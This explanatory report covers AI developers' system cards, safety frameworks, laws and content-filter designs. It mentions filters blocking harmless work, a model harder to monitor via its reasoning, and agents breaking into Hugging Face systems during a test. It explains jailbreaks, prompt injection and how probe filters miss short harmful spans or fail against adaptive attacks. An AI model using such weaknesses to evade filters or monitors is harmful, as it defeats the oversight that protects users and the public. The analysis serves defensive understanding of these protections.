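# What AI developers' model cards and safety frameworks disclose about content filters and adversarial testing

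## Model cards, safety frameworks and the protections they describe

A model card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a model. It describes what the model can do, where it fails, how the developer tested it and what protections it has. A system card includes the same information and also describes the product around the model, such as the chat application and its filters. Developers use the names loosely. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists its system cards under the heading "Model cards" on its developer site. A safety framework is a policy that a developer applies to successive models. It lists the dangerous abilities the developer will test for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the protections required at each level of ability. A level that triggers stronger protections is called a capability threshold.

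Model cards began as an academic proposal. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues suggested that every trained model come with a short document stating its intended uses and how well it performs for different groups of people. Safety frameworks came later, out of concern about catastrophic misuse. Anthropic (2025) dates the first version of its framework to September 2023, and sixteen AI companies each promised to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. They added that most such risk management remained voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write parts of it into law.

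### Who publishes what

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google divide the material differently, so a reader interested in content filters, for example, has to look in a different place for each company.

Anthropic issues a system card with every model and, on a separate schedule, a risk report covering all its models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says that the card covers the new model and how it changes the overall assessment of risk, while the risk report discusses the protections in depth. The card can therefore be brief even on serious risks. It lists the protections against chemical and biological weapons in a single sentence: real-time filters, controls on who is exempt from them, a bounty programme for people who report flaws, rapid response to new attacks, and security against theft of the model. It refers the reader to the risk report for why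 some risk remains.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, puts nearly everything into the system card. The contents list of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) runs from training data through dangerous capabilities to safeguards and threat modelling. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, instead publishes full test results and plans for protections in safety reports and summarises them in shorter model cards.

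| Developer | Published with a model | Safety framework | Longer report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | System card; newest for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Responsible Scaling Policy; first version September 2023, thresholds changed in 2026 | Risk Report, August 2026, on all its models |
| OpenAI | System card; newest for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, 17 November 2026 | Preparedness Framework; first version December 2023, second version April 2025 | None of the same kind: the system card holds the risk assessment |
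| Google | Model card, as a summary | Frontier Safety Framework; version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Safety report on a single model; Gemini 3 Pro's was the one on its safety page in July 2026 |

A card can also change after publication. OpenAI released its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and amended it on three later days that month, once to correct health-test scores that a misconfigured test had distorted. Anthropic added a change log to its *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 within two days, including an entry about the original description of one set of safeguards. Anyone who quotes a figure from a card should note the version's date.

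### One request and the layers it meets

If a member of the public asks Claude for help breaking into a company's server, several separate protections are meant to keep that person from getting a useful answer. Together, these protections make up the developer's safeguards.

Access rules come first because they determine which version of the model a would-be intruder can reach. Anthropic sells its strongest model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both use the same underlying model. Fable has strong protections in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos, so the intruder would be using Fable.

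The request then goes through a content filter, a system separate from the model's own judgment that can block a reply. (Some filters analyze text and others analyze the model's internal numerical state; the section after next describes both.) If the filter flags the request, a weaker model, called a fallback model, may still answer it. According to *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for that model, most Claude applications pass flagged cybersecurity questions to the older Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions to Opus 5.

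If the filter lets the request through, the outcome depends on refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests on its own. A well-trained model might refuse to help with the break-in and offer to explain how the company could secure its server.

Account enforcement works more slowly. By default, Anthropic keeps Fable conversations for 30 days for safety monitoring, which allows time to notice patterns that no single message reveals. A developer can then restrict or close an account based on such a pattern. Account flags can also change how a model responds. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of borderline requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

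The same words could also come from a security firm that the server's owner has hired to test it, and the filter cannot reliably distinguish the two from the text alone. Developers therefore run trusted access programmes, in which they vet users and then loosen the filters for them. Anthropic has one for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences.

This arrangement is generally called defence in depth. In *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) compare it to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where every slice has holes and harm gets through only where the holes line up.

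### Terms for attacks and errors

An invented example illustrates the main terms. A public library runs a chatbot that recommends novels and has instructed it never to give away an ending.

A *jailbreak* is an input designed to make a model give help it is meant to refuse. A reader who learns who the murderer was by asking the chatbot to rewrite the last chapter as a school play has jailbroken it. If the same request works on every novel in the catalogue, it is a *universal jailbreak*. Developers fear these most because a single one gives access to many forbidden subjects.

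*Prompt injection* means hostile instructions that try to override those of the user or the developer. For example, a chatbot might look up book reviews on the web, and a novelist might have hidden a line in one of them telling any AI that reads it to recommend his book. The user is the victim of this kind of attack, which OpenAI calls indirect prompt injection. OpenAI uses "direct" prompt injection for a user's attempt to override the developer's instructions, which is close to a jailbreak. Bengio and colleagues use the term more broadly in their 2025 update, for inputs designed to get around safeguards in general. Two published rates for "prompt injection" may therefore measure quite different things.

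*Red-teaming* is deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do. For example, the library pays six students to spend a week trying to make the chatbot reveal endings. Programs can also carry out the attacks. *Over-refusal* is being too strict and declining or blocking a harmless request, as when the chatbot won't say how many pages a novel has in case the number reveals something about the plot.

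### Why a test of one layer says little about the others

Most numbers in a system card measure only one or a few layers of protection, and results can differ greatly depending on which layers are included. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 clearly harmful requests in seven languages and counted the share of answers that did not further the harm. The share was 94.67% through the API, which programmers use to connect to the model directly, and 99.53% on claude.ai, the company's consumer site. The site adds standing instructions to every conversation, and with them the share of answers that furthered the harm fell from about 5.3% to about 0.5%. Anthropic ran both tests without its content filters.

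Measurements of over-refusal show the same gap. Fable 5.1 refused 0% of harmless requests about sensitive subjects through the API, but Anthropic warns in the same document that its cybersecurity filters will continue to block some harmless work "out of an abundance of caution". The test measured only whether the model declined, so the 0% figure doesn't rule out interruptions by the filters.

OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests in the GPT-6 Astra card on the model alone. It notes that they cover "only" one layer, and that filters and other safeguards in production make a successful attack much harder. That may well be true, but the jailbreak scores do not measure how much harder those safeguards make an attack.

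Measuring how well two layers of protection work together requires testing the assembled system, because separate tests don't show whether both layers fail on the same requests. In a hypothetical system, refusal training stops 95% of harmful requests and a filter, tested separately, also stops 95%. If their failures are unrelated, one harmful request in 400 gets through. If the filter misses the same requests as the model, one in 20 gets through. Attackers also don't choose requests at random, but look for ones that get past both layers.

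Readers therefore have to check which configuration each test used, and the names don't always make this clear. In the summary of the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as the same model as Fable 5.1 with "more permissive safeguards", but in its notes on method it describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards. In the chapter on harmful requests, it treats the two names as interchangeable unless it says otherwise. Each usage makes sense in context, but a reader who compares a Mythos figure from one chapter with a figure from another may be comparing a protected system with an unprotected one.

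### The developer as author, tester and seller

All these documents have a more basic difficulty, which is that the company that writes the card also designed most of the tests in it, decided what counts as passing, and sells the model. Anthropic's page for Fable 5.2 presents "robust safeguards" alongside the price per million tokens and benchmark scores against competitors. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 in-house and hired the outside firms that attacked the model's filters. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak prompts came from attacker models such as its own GPT-Red.

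The numbers may still be accurate, but an interested party decides which attacks to try, how long to persist, how strictly to grade and which result to put in the summary. Deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold also takes judgment. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls these decisions at Anthropic ultimately "a function of vibes", though he thinks most turn out well and disputes only one in the newest card.

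In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Michael Riegler and colleagues at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared that June 2026 card with four earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They concluded that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results because these depend on internal test software, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to customers. They also objected that Anthropic had reported declines in safety "quietly beneath a reassuring headline", and they found similar limitations at the other two companies.

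Developers do publish results that reflect badly on them. In the executive summary of the September card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic states that the model gave undesirable answers to harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent predecessors. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra lists among its main points that the model has become harder to monitor through its written reasoning. Such admissions are probably more reliable than favourable scores, because the companies had a motive to leave them out, but they still come from tests that the companies chose to run.

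Developers also withhold some detail on purpose, mainly because it would help attackers. Anthropic says in its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) that it removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, along with commercially sensitive information whose release would not benefit the public enough to justify it. Anthropic gave the same two reasons in its February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

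The first ground is serious. A filter estimates statistically which requests look dangerous, and a person who knew its exact threshold could write requests that fall just below it. A working jailbreak printed in a system card would soon be used. But the argument does not cover everything a developer might like to omit. Anthropic discloses that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter works in two stages and that it allows searches for flaws in source code but blocks them in compiled programs, so the company evidently thinks it can safely publish a general design and a policy. The same ought to hold for the number of attacks the testers tried, the hours they spent and the share of harmless requests the filter blocks. An attacker might use such figures to judge whether persistence is likely to work, but they reveal very little about how to succeed.

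Where secrecy is justified, a developer can show the hidden text to an outside reviewer. Anthropic gave the unredacted pilot report to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and asked it to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. This gives the public a second opinion on the redactions, though from a reviewer that the developer gave access to.

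## What safety frameworks and laws require developers to do and publish

Anthropic chose to ask METR for that opinion on its redactions, and much of what developers disclose about their protections is also voluntary. They disclose it under safety frameworks that they write, interpret and can amend. Anthropic issued five versions of its framework between February and July 2026. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have begun to make some of this compulsory, largely by requiring companies to have a framework and follow it. The exact wording of the frameworks therefore matters more than it did when they were only promises.

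Once a model crosses a threshold under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) or OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, someone inside the company judges whether its protections meet the required standard. Anthropic's policy is at version 3.4, which has been in effect since 8 July and is still listed as current on a page that Anthropic (2026) last updated on 2 December.

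### The abilities that trigger protections

The three companies set similar thresholds for biological weapons. Anthropic's lower threshold is a model that can "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Its higher threshold is a model that can replace one of the few hundred specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to design a new weapon, with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. For biology, its card for GPT-6 Astra describes High as a novice pursuing a known pathogen and Critical as an expert pursuing a novel one. A model reaches Google's critical level, which also covers nuclear and radiological weapons, by giving "low to medium resourced actors" enough help to cause additional expected harm "at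 severe scale". In April Google added a lower level for harm that would be significant but less than severe.

They differ much more on cybersecurity. Anthropic's policy has no cybersecurity threshold, so the cyber filters on Claude Fable come from other company decisions. Anthropic could loosen them without breaching any threshold in the policy, although it has promised to report noteworthy changes to protections described in a risk report. A model reaches Google's cyber level if it gives enough help with "high impact cyber attacks" to cause severe additional harm. OpenAI's Critical level is far more specific. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

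Deciding whether a model has crossed one of these lines still takes judgment. Google says its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show this. OpenAI sets numerical markers for some tests. For example, one test asks models to find errors in laboratory procedures. Its marker for High ability is 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and Astra scored 48.44%. OpenAI also set provisional markers for three newer tests of Critical biological ability, based partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, and Astra scored below all of them. OpenAI calls these markers "indicative", so it considers whether a model has crossed one but does not decide on that basis alone.

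### The standard that protections must meet

OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model rated High must have them before release, and one rated Critical must also have them during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that this requirement "doesn't really say anything", because any level of danger would call for sufficient protection. The same objection could be made to Google's requirement that the remaining risk be at "an acceptable level".

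Google lists factors it may consider, including how often the protected model refuses, how well it resists jailbreaks, how widely Google plans to release it and how often people have attempted such misuse before. Google alone judges how much evidence is enough. It applies its misuse standard only to external releases, whereas OpenAI's rule for Critical models also covers internal work.

Anthropic makes the most concrete promise, though only for chemical and biological weapons. It will keep content filters "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", the first generation of its filters, which it deployed in 2025. It also promises controls on which trusted users are exempt, along with red-teaming and bug bounties. Someone with access to both the old and new filters could test the robustness promise by running the same attacks on each. However, the policy doesn't require this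 comparison, and its standard stays fixed even as attackers improve.

None of the three frameworks sets a numerical standard of robustness, such as a maximum share of attacks that may succeed. One reason not to set one is that a success rate depends heavily on the attacks in the test. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of the cyber jailbreak prompts in a set where Astra refused 91.5%, but that set targets GPT models specifically, and the same percentage on another company's set could mean something quite different. The frameworks also don't use a measure of effort, such as the hours that skilled attackers need to find a universal jailbreak, though it would probably carry over better from one model to the next.

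Anthropic's separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that the company says are not "hard commitments", comes closest to setting a measurable target. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, its in-house methods for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological filters had to match or exceed the combined findings of the several hundred people in its bug bounty. Anthropic recorded the goal as complete on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early. But the goal only compares how well the two groups find jailbreaks, so Anthropic could have met it even if both often broke the filters.

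Anthropic's commitments were broader in the October 2024 version of its policy, which retained a commitment not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards and required any system open to the general public to pass intensive red-teaming. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and separated what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The more demanding standard is now a recommendation that developers across the industry have a "strong case" that their protections are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". Anthropic expects to meet this standard for the lower biological threshold but does not guarantee it.

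Anthropic argues that if one developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by researchers at the AI governance institute GovAI, says that being honest about such constraints is better than making commitments a company won't keep. It also warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

All three companies may consider what their rivals do, so one release with weak safeguards could lead several companies to lower their standards. If another developer has released a comparable model with weaker protections, Google may count that as evidence that its own release adds little risk. Anthropic permits the same argument, but when the argument plays a major role, the risk report needs explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the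 board. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and that it would announce the change.

### Who decides, and what the public is owed

At Anthropic, staff experts draft the risk report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then "make the ultimate determination". The board and the Trust learn of the decision afterwards, except in cases where they must approve the report.

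At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders, reviews the safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the group can recommend approval, more tests or stronger protections, and that leadership makes the final decision. Google leaves this to "the appropriate governance function," which it does not name. When a model has reached a critical level, that body must also have a safety case, which Google defines as an "assessable argument" that severe risks have been reduced to an acceptable level.

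None of the three developers gives outsiders a vote. Anthropic defines their role most clearly, but it must commission a public external review only when a risk report covers a model that can automate AI research and the published version omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. A model that crossed only the biological thresholds would not trigger a review, however heavily Anthropic redacted the report, unless the Trust asked for one. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic, sees the report with only legally necessary redactions, and may publish criticism of the company's conduct that reveals nothing confidential. Anthropic also commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it followed its own procedures, but this check does not assess whether its decisions were sound.

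The promises to publish are just as uneven. Anthropic must issue a public risk report every three to six months. The report must describe the protections and discuss how well they work, estimate the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic must also disclose that each redaction exists and try to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees receive the full text and could object if the public version is misleading. Until July 2026, the policy promised the full text to all staff with regular clearance. GovAI's researchers value these reports for their transparency but note that they still largely depend on self-reporting.

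OpenAI committed in 2025 to keep publishing its findings with each frontier model. Google does not promise in its framework to publish anything about safeguards. It says it will "aim to share relevant information" with governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. Google's model cards and safety reports therefore go beyond what its framework requires, and Google could shorten them without violating it.

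### How OpenAI decided to release GPT-6 Astra

Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, and the company released it less than a month after beginning to suspect that it might be. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded from internal tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor the model wherever it acted as an agent, including in training.

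Some training, including part of Astra's, had also stopped for two weeks after a separate incident in which AI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 28 August, OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and declared the safeguards sufficient for release. Astra came out on 3 September.

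The rating required some judgment, because the threshold refers to "many" hardened systems and OpenAI's most direct evidence concerned two. Its experts had Astra attack a browser and an operating system, and supervised without giving technical help. Astra compromised the official release of the browser after a total of 41 hours, and within 12 hours it had a working attack that gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system. Irregular, a security company that OpenAI brought in, reported weaker results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have used these results to argue that Astra fell short of Critical, but it chose the stricter reading.

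The choice meant that Astra needed tighter controls on its use inside OpenAI. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI added to the family later that month, rated only High and kept the previous generation's safeguards. OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and its release for several weeks while it built and tested further protections, including the real-time monitors described in the next section.

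OpenAI's reasons for concluding that these protections were enough are harder to follow. Staff wrote an internal Safeguards Report, the Safety Advisory Group used it to make a recommendation, and leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI published a chapter in the system card that it describes as a summary of the report, without details that might help attackers. The chapter contains a good deal of evidence, including test scores and accounts of attempted attacks, but the framework sets no passing score for readers to compare the results with.

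OpenAI comes closest to explaining what it considers enough when it discusses universal jailbreaks. It thinks some probably exist for any model of this kind, and it aims to make an attacker spend "considerable time and effort" on finding one. That goal is reasonable, but "considerable" is about as vague as "sufficiently".

When OpenAI declared the safeguards sufficient on 1 September, it said a new wave of red-teaming with its latest automated attackers was still under way, so at least some of the evidence was not yet available. In the card published two days later, OpenAI acknowledged that searches for new methods had found further jailbreaks, for which it had added protections.

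### How researchers grade the frameworks

Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%, so much of what the researchers looked for was missing from all twelve frameworks. One of the most common gaps was the lack of a quantified limit on acceptable risk, and the current frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still don't include one for misuse.

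The grades measure the quality of each company's written framework, not how closely the company follows it. The researchers published them in December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy and Google revised its own, so the scores for those two companies are out of date.

METR's survey of common elements in such frameworks lists what they contain but does not score them. It finds that most companies cover capability thresholds, security for the model's weights, protections at release, conditions for stopping, and some arrangement for accountability. Frameworks that cover the same topics can still differ greatly in substance, as the comparison of Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's decision procedures shows.

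### What the law adds

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish and comply with a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess risks and the effectiveness of their protections. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though the act doesn't require anyone to hire an evaluator.

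A company may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

SB 53 holds a company to its own written commitments, so vague commitments are harder to enforce. An attorney general could prove that a developer skipped a promised review far more easily than that it failed to minimise a risk sufficiently. A company's best-known framework may also not be the one it must follow under the law. Anthropic notes in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it addresses SB 53's requirements in a separate compliance document, so a breach of the policy is not automatically a breach of the law.

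The European Union asks for more, but much of it goes only to regulators. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must carry out and document adversarial testing. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, is a voluntary way of showing compliance. Signatories send their framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a suitable evaluator. The code is therefore stricter than SB 53 on outside testing, but it is weaker on publication. Signatories must publish only summaries, and only where these are necessary to assess or reduce the risk. They may remove commercially sensitive material and anything that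 would undermine the protections.

METR (2025) has written a template safety framework that any company may copy. An earlier version followed a draft of the code. The template has headings for independent external assessors, the effectiveness of protections, and the contents and updating of model reports. A company that filled these in would have to be explicit about several matters that Google's framework leaves open.

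| Law | Applies from | Enforced by | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| EU, AI Act (general-purpose models) | August 2025; Commission's enforcement powers from August 2026 | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

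The American fines are small for companies with billions in revenue, and the duty not to mislead may influence them more. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's law, including the duty to publish and follow a framework. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. Unlike California's law, the act also sets up an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. It does not apply until 1 January 2027, so no developer can have been penalized under it in 2026.

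## How the disclosed content filters work

None of these laws prescribes a design for content filters, but cost has constrained how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build theirs. A language model handles unfamiliar kinds of message better than a simpler program, but running one on every message is expensive. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) notes that adding a second model as capable as the first could double the cost of the service. OpenAI therefore runs a cheap check on every conversation and an expensive one only on those the cheap check flags. Anthropic's cybersecurity filter for Claude Fable 5.1 also has two stages, and researchers at Google DeepMind have tested a similar arrangement.

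### Filters that read the model's internal state

The check that takes little compute can reuse numbers the main model has already calculated. When a language model processes a message, it splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers. It recalculates these numbers, called activations, in a series of layers. Activations reflect the text's meaning as well as its words, so a message about picking locks tends to produce a different pattern from one about picking apples.

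An activation classifier, or probe, is a small program that learns to recognise such patterns. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained one to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They ran harmful and harmless prompts through Gemini 2.5 Flash, recorded the activations from a middle layer, and adjusted the probe until its predictions matched the correct labels.

In the simplest version, the probe multiplies each number in a token's list by a weight and adds up the results, which gives that token a score. It then averages the scores over the message. For a message of n tokens with activations x₁ to xₙ, and a list of weights w, the calculation is:

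score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

The probe then adds a constant to the score and converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. If this number is above a chosen threshold, the system intervenes. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also interrupts more harmless users. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. The researchers' best probes needed less than a ten-thousandth of the computation of a check by a language model.

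Averaging works badly on long messages. Suppose a programmer pastes in 10,000 tokens, of which 9,980 are ordinary code and 20 are a request for help with an attack. If each ordinary token scores −1, each harmful one scores 5, and any average above 0 counts as harmful, the message averages −0.988 and passes. The Google DeepMind team addressed this by scoring a message on its worst part. One of their probes takes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest result, which in this example would be 5. Another option was to train the simpler probes on long messages, but that made training more than ten times as expensive.

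Another system combines a probe with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. It treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is at or below a lower threshold, and as harmful if the score is at or above an upper threshold. Flash judges the prompts that score in between. When Flash judged 8% of the prompts, the combination had a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide.

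Kramár and colleagues report that their probe techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the filter. Such a probe is therefore best used as a low-compute way to sort ordinary traffic, with other protections behind it.

### OpenAI's topical classifiers and mid-reply pause

OpenAI screens GPT-6 Astra's conversations for two areas of risk: biology and chemistry, and cybersecurity. Every conversation goes through two tiers.

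The first tier checks only whether the content concerns one of these areas. It consists of activation classifiers and an updated version of the topical classifiers that OpenAI used for GPT-5.5 and earlier models. A flag from any one of them sends the content to the second tier. Even a harmless request, such as a schoolchild's question about how vaccines work, might well be flagged. OpenAI can flag content this freely because the first tier doesn't block anything.

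The second tier is a language model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. It determines which category in a written taxonomy of threats the response belongs to, if any, and blocks the response if that category is high-risk. The filter is stricter than the model's own refusal training. For example, it restricts the help that people outside the trusted access programme can get with large-scale searches for software flaws.

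For uses it considers higher-risk, OpenAI adds a system that can interrupt a reply while the user is reading it. Chat products usually show a reply as the model writes it, so a filter that waited for the end would act too late. Activation classifiers monitor Astra as it writes. If their results suggest that harmful content may be coming, the system stops sending text to the user and runs a separate check. If the check confirms the harm, the reply ends; otherwise, the system resumes sending text. The system also passes worrying conversations to the safety reasoner.

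A false alarm from these activation classifiers therefore makes the user wait briefly. In Google DeepMind's experiment, however, a high enough probe score was enough to classify a prompt as harmful without a second check. OpenAI's arrangement disrupts innocent users less, but it depends more on the second check, which can release harmful text that the activation classifier had correctly caught.

Activation classifiers also need more upkeep than filters that read text. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train and tune new classifiers for each one, whereas a text filter can in principle stay in place when the model changes.

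OpenAI trains its biology filters separately from Astra's own refusals of dangerous biology requests. This is meant to "decorrelate" the two, which should make them less likely to miss the same requests. But both still reflect OpenAI's idea of what is dangerous, and a method that its experts did not foresee could get past both.

### How a safety reasoner applies a written policy

OpenAI describes Astra's safety reasoner as similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that anyone can download. According to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), these models take a written policy and a piece of content, reason about them in writing, and label the content.

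The library could use such a model to check its novel-recommending chatbot's answers. The library's policy might forbid any answer that reveals who committed the crime, but allow page counts, themes and reviews. Suppose the chatbot drafts "You'll never trust a gardener again." Given the policy and the draft, the safety reasoner might reason that the sentence names nobody but points clearly to one character, and label it as revealing the ending. The library's software would then hold the answer back, whereas a filter that searched for the word "murderer" would have let it through.

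If the librarians later decided that anyone may discuss the endings of books more than a century old, they would only have to edit the policy, and the reasoner would apply the new version to the next answer. The main advantage of this design is that a developer that discovers a new kind of misuse can write a rule against it the same day, without first collecting examples and retraining a filter.

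OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and it recommends considering one for more complex risks. Applying several policies at once is also hard, even for a model trained to do it. In one internal test of this, OpenAI counted an item as correct only if the model got every label right. Its internal Safety Reasoner got 52.2% of items right, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model 46.3%, and GPT-5 with reasoning 43.2%. Because of this all-or-nothing scoring, the figures don't measure the share of dangerous requests that a filter would catch.

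The written reasoning isn't fully reliable either. OpenAI warns that it can contain invented material, including language that doesn't match the policy the model was supposed to apply. An employee reviewing a blocked reply therefore can't assume the reasoning shows why the model chose its label.

Reasoning before answering also takes time, so OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to select what its internal reasoner will examine. In some circumstances, it runs the reasoner asynchronously, so the conversation continues during the check. The user gets a faster reply but may see some harmful text before the system intervenes. The mid-reply pause avoids this exposure in the conversations it covers.

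The public models are a better guide to the method than to Astra's protection. OpenAI trained them without additional biological or cybersecurity data, but trained Astra's reasoner specifically for its task. OpenAI also keeps its safeguard policies internal, so outsiders can't test what the public models would block under Astra's rules.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic also starts from written rules, but it uses them earlier, when it trains the filter. Its constitutional classifiers take their name from a "constitution", which here means a list of the kinds of content that a filter should allow or forbid. (Claude's constitution, which describes the values that Anthropic wants the model itself to have, is a different document.)

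Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic presented the method in early 2025. They used a language model to generate many harmful and harmless example requests and replies from the list, then trained the filters on them. To prepare the filters for disguised requests, they also had the model translate and rephrase examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. One filter checked what the user wrote, and another scored the reply as it appeared and could stop it partway through.

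Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, described a newer version in 2026. It evaluates each reply together with the preceding conversation, since a reply that looks harmless on its own may be dangerous as the answer to a particular question. It also includes activation classifiers and uses a first stage that needs little compute to select exchanges for a second stage that needs more.

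OpenAI's reasoner receives the policy as input whenever it judges a reply. A constitutional classifier relies only on what it learned from its training examples, so Anthropic must generate new examples and retrain it when the rules change. But the classifier doesn't need to reason at length about each message.

According to the system card for Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic's newer filters cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, distillation (using Claude's answers to train another model) and frontier AI development. The filter for AI development targets tasks such as building the systems that train large models or designing specialised chips. Anthropic worries that other developers could use Claude to build equally dangerous models without comparable safeguards. It says the filter should leave the vast majority of AI research unaffected.

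Fable 5 has two kinds of biology filter. Anthropic already used the first kind on its recent frontier models to block harmful chemical and biological uses. It added the second kind because it was less sure than before that its model was below the higher biological threshold, which concerns novel weapons. These added filters restrict access to advanced biological research abilities, even for people with no harmful purpose. When one of them triggers, a less capable Opus model takes over.

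### What happens when Fable falls back to Opus

When a filter flags a harmless question, a fallback model lets the user get an answer instead of nothing. The answer comes from Opus, which is already available to the public, so the user loses only the difference in ability between the two models. That difference can be large. On cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because the filters kept detecting the subject and switching models. Without those filters, the same underlying model scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws.

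This arrangement lets Anthropic set its filters to trigger easily. The company says it prioritised "robustness and coverage" to launch Fable 5 sooner, and that it would work on precision afterwards. Many of the early interruptions must therefore have affected legitimate work, though the fallback made them less disruptive.

Whether the fallback is automatic depends on the interface. In Anthropic's web, desktop and mobile apps, Opus answers and the user sees a notice naming the model that answered. Programmers using the company's main API get a block by default, with a code for the category of refusal. They can write software to retry the request with another model, or ask Anthropic to switch automatically. In some other Claude interfaces, the switch is automatic and customers cannot turn it off.

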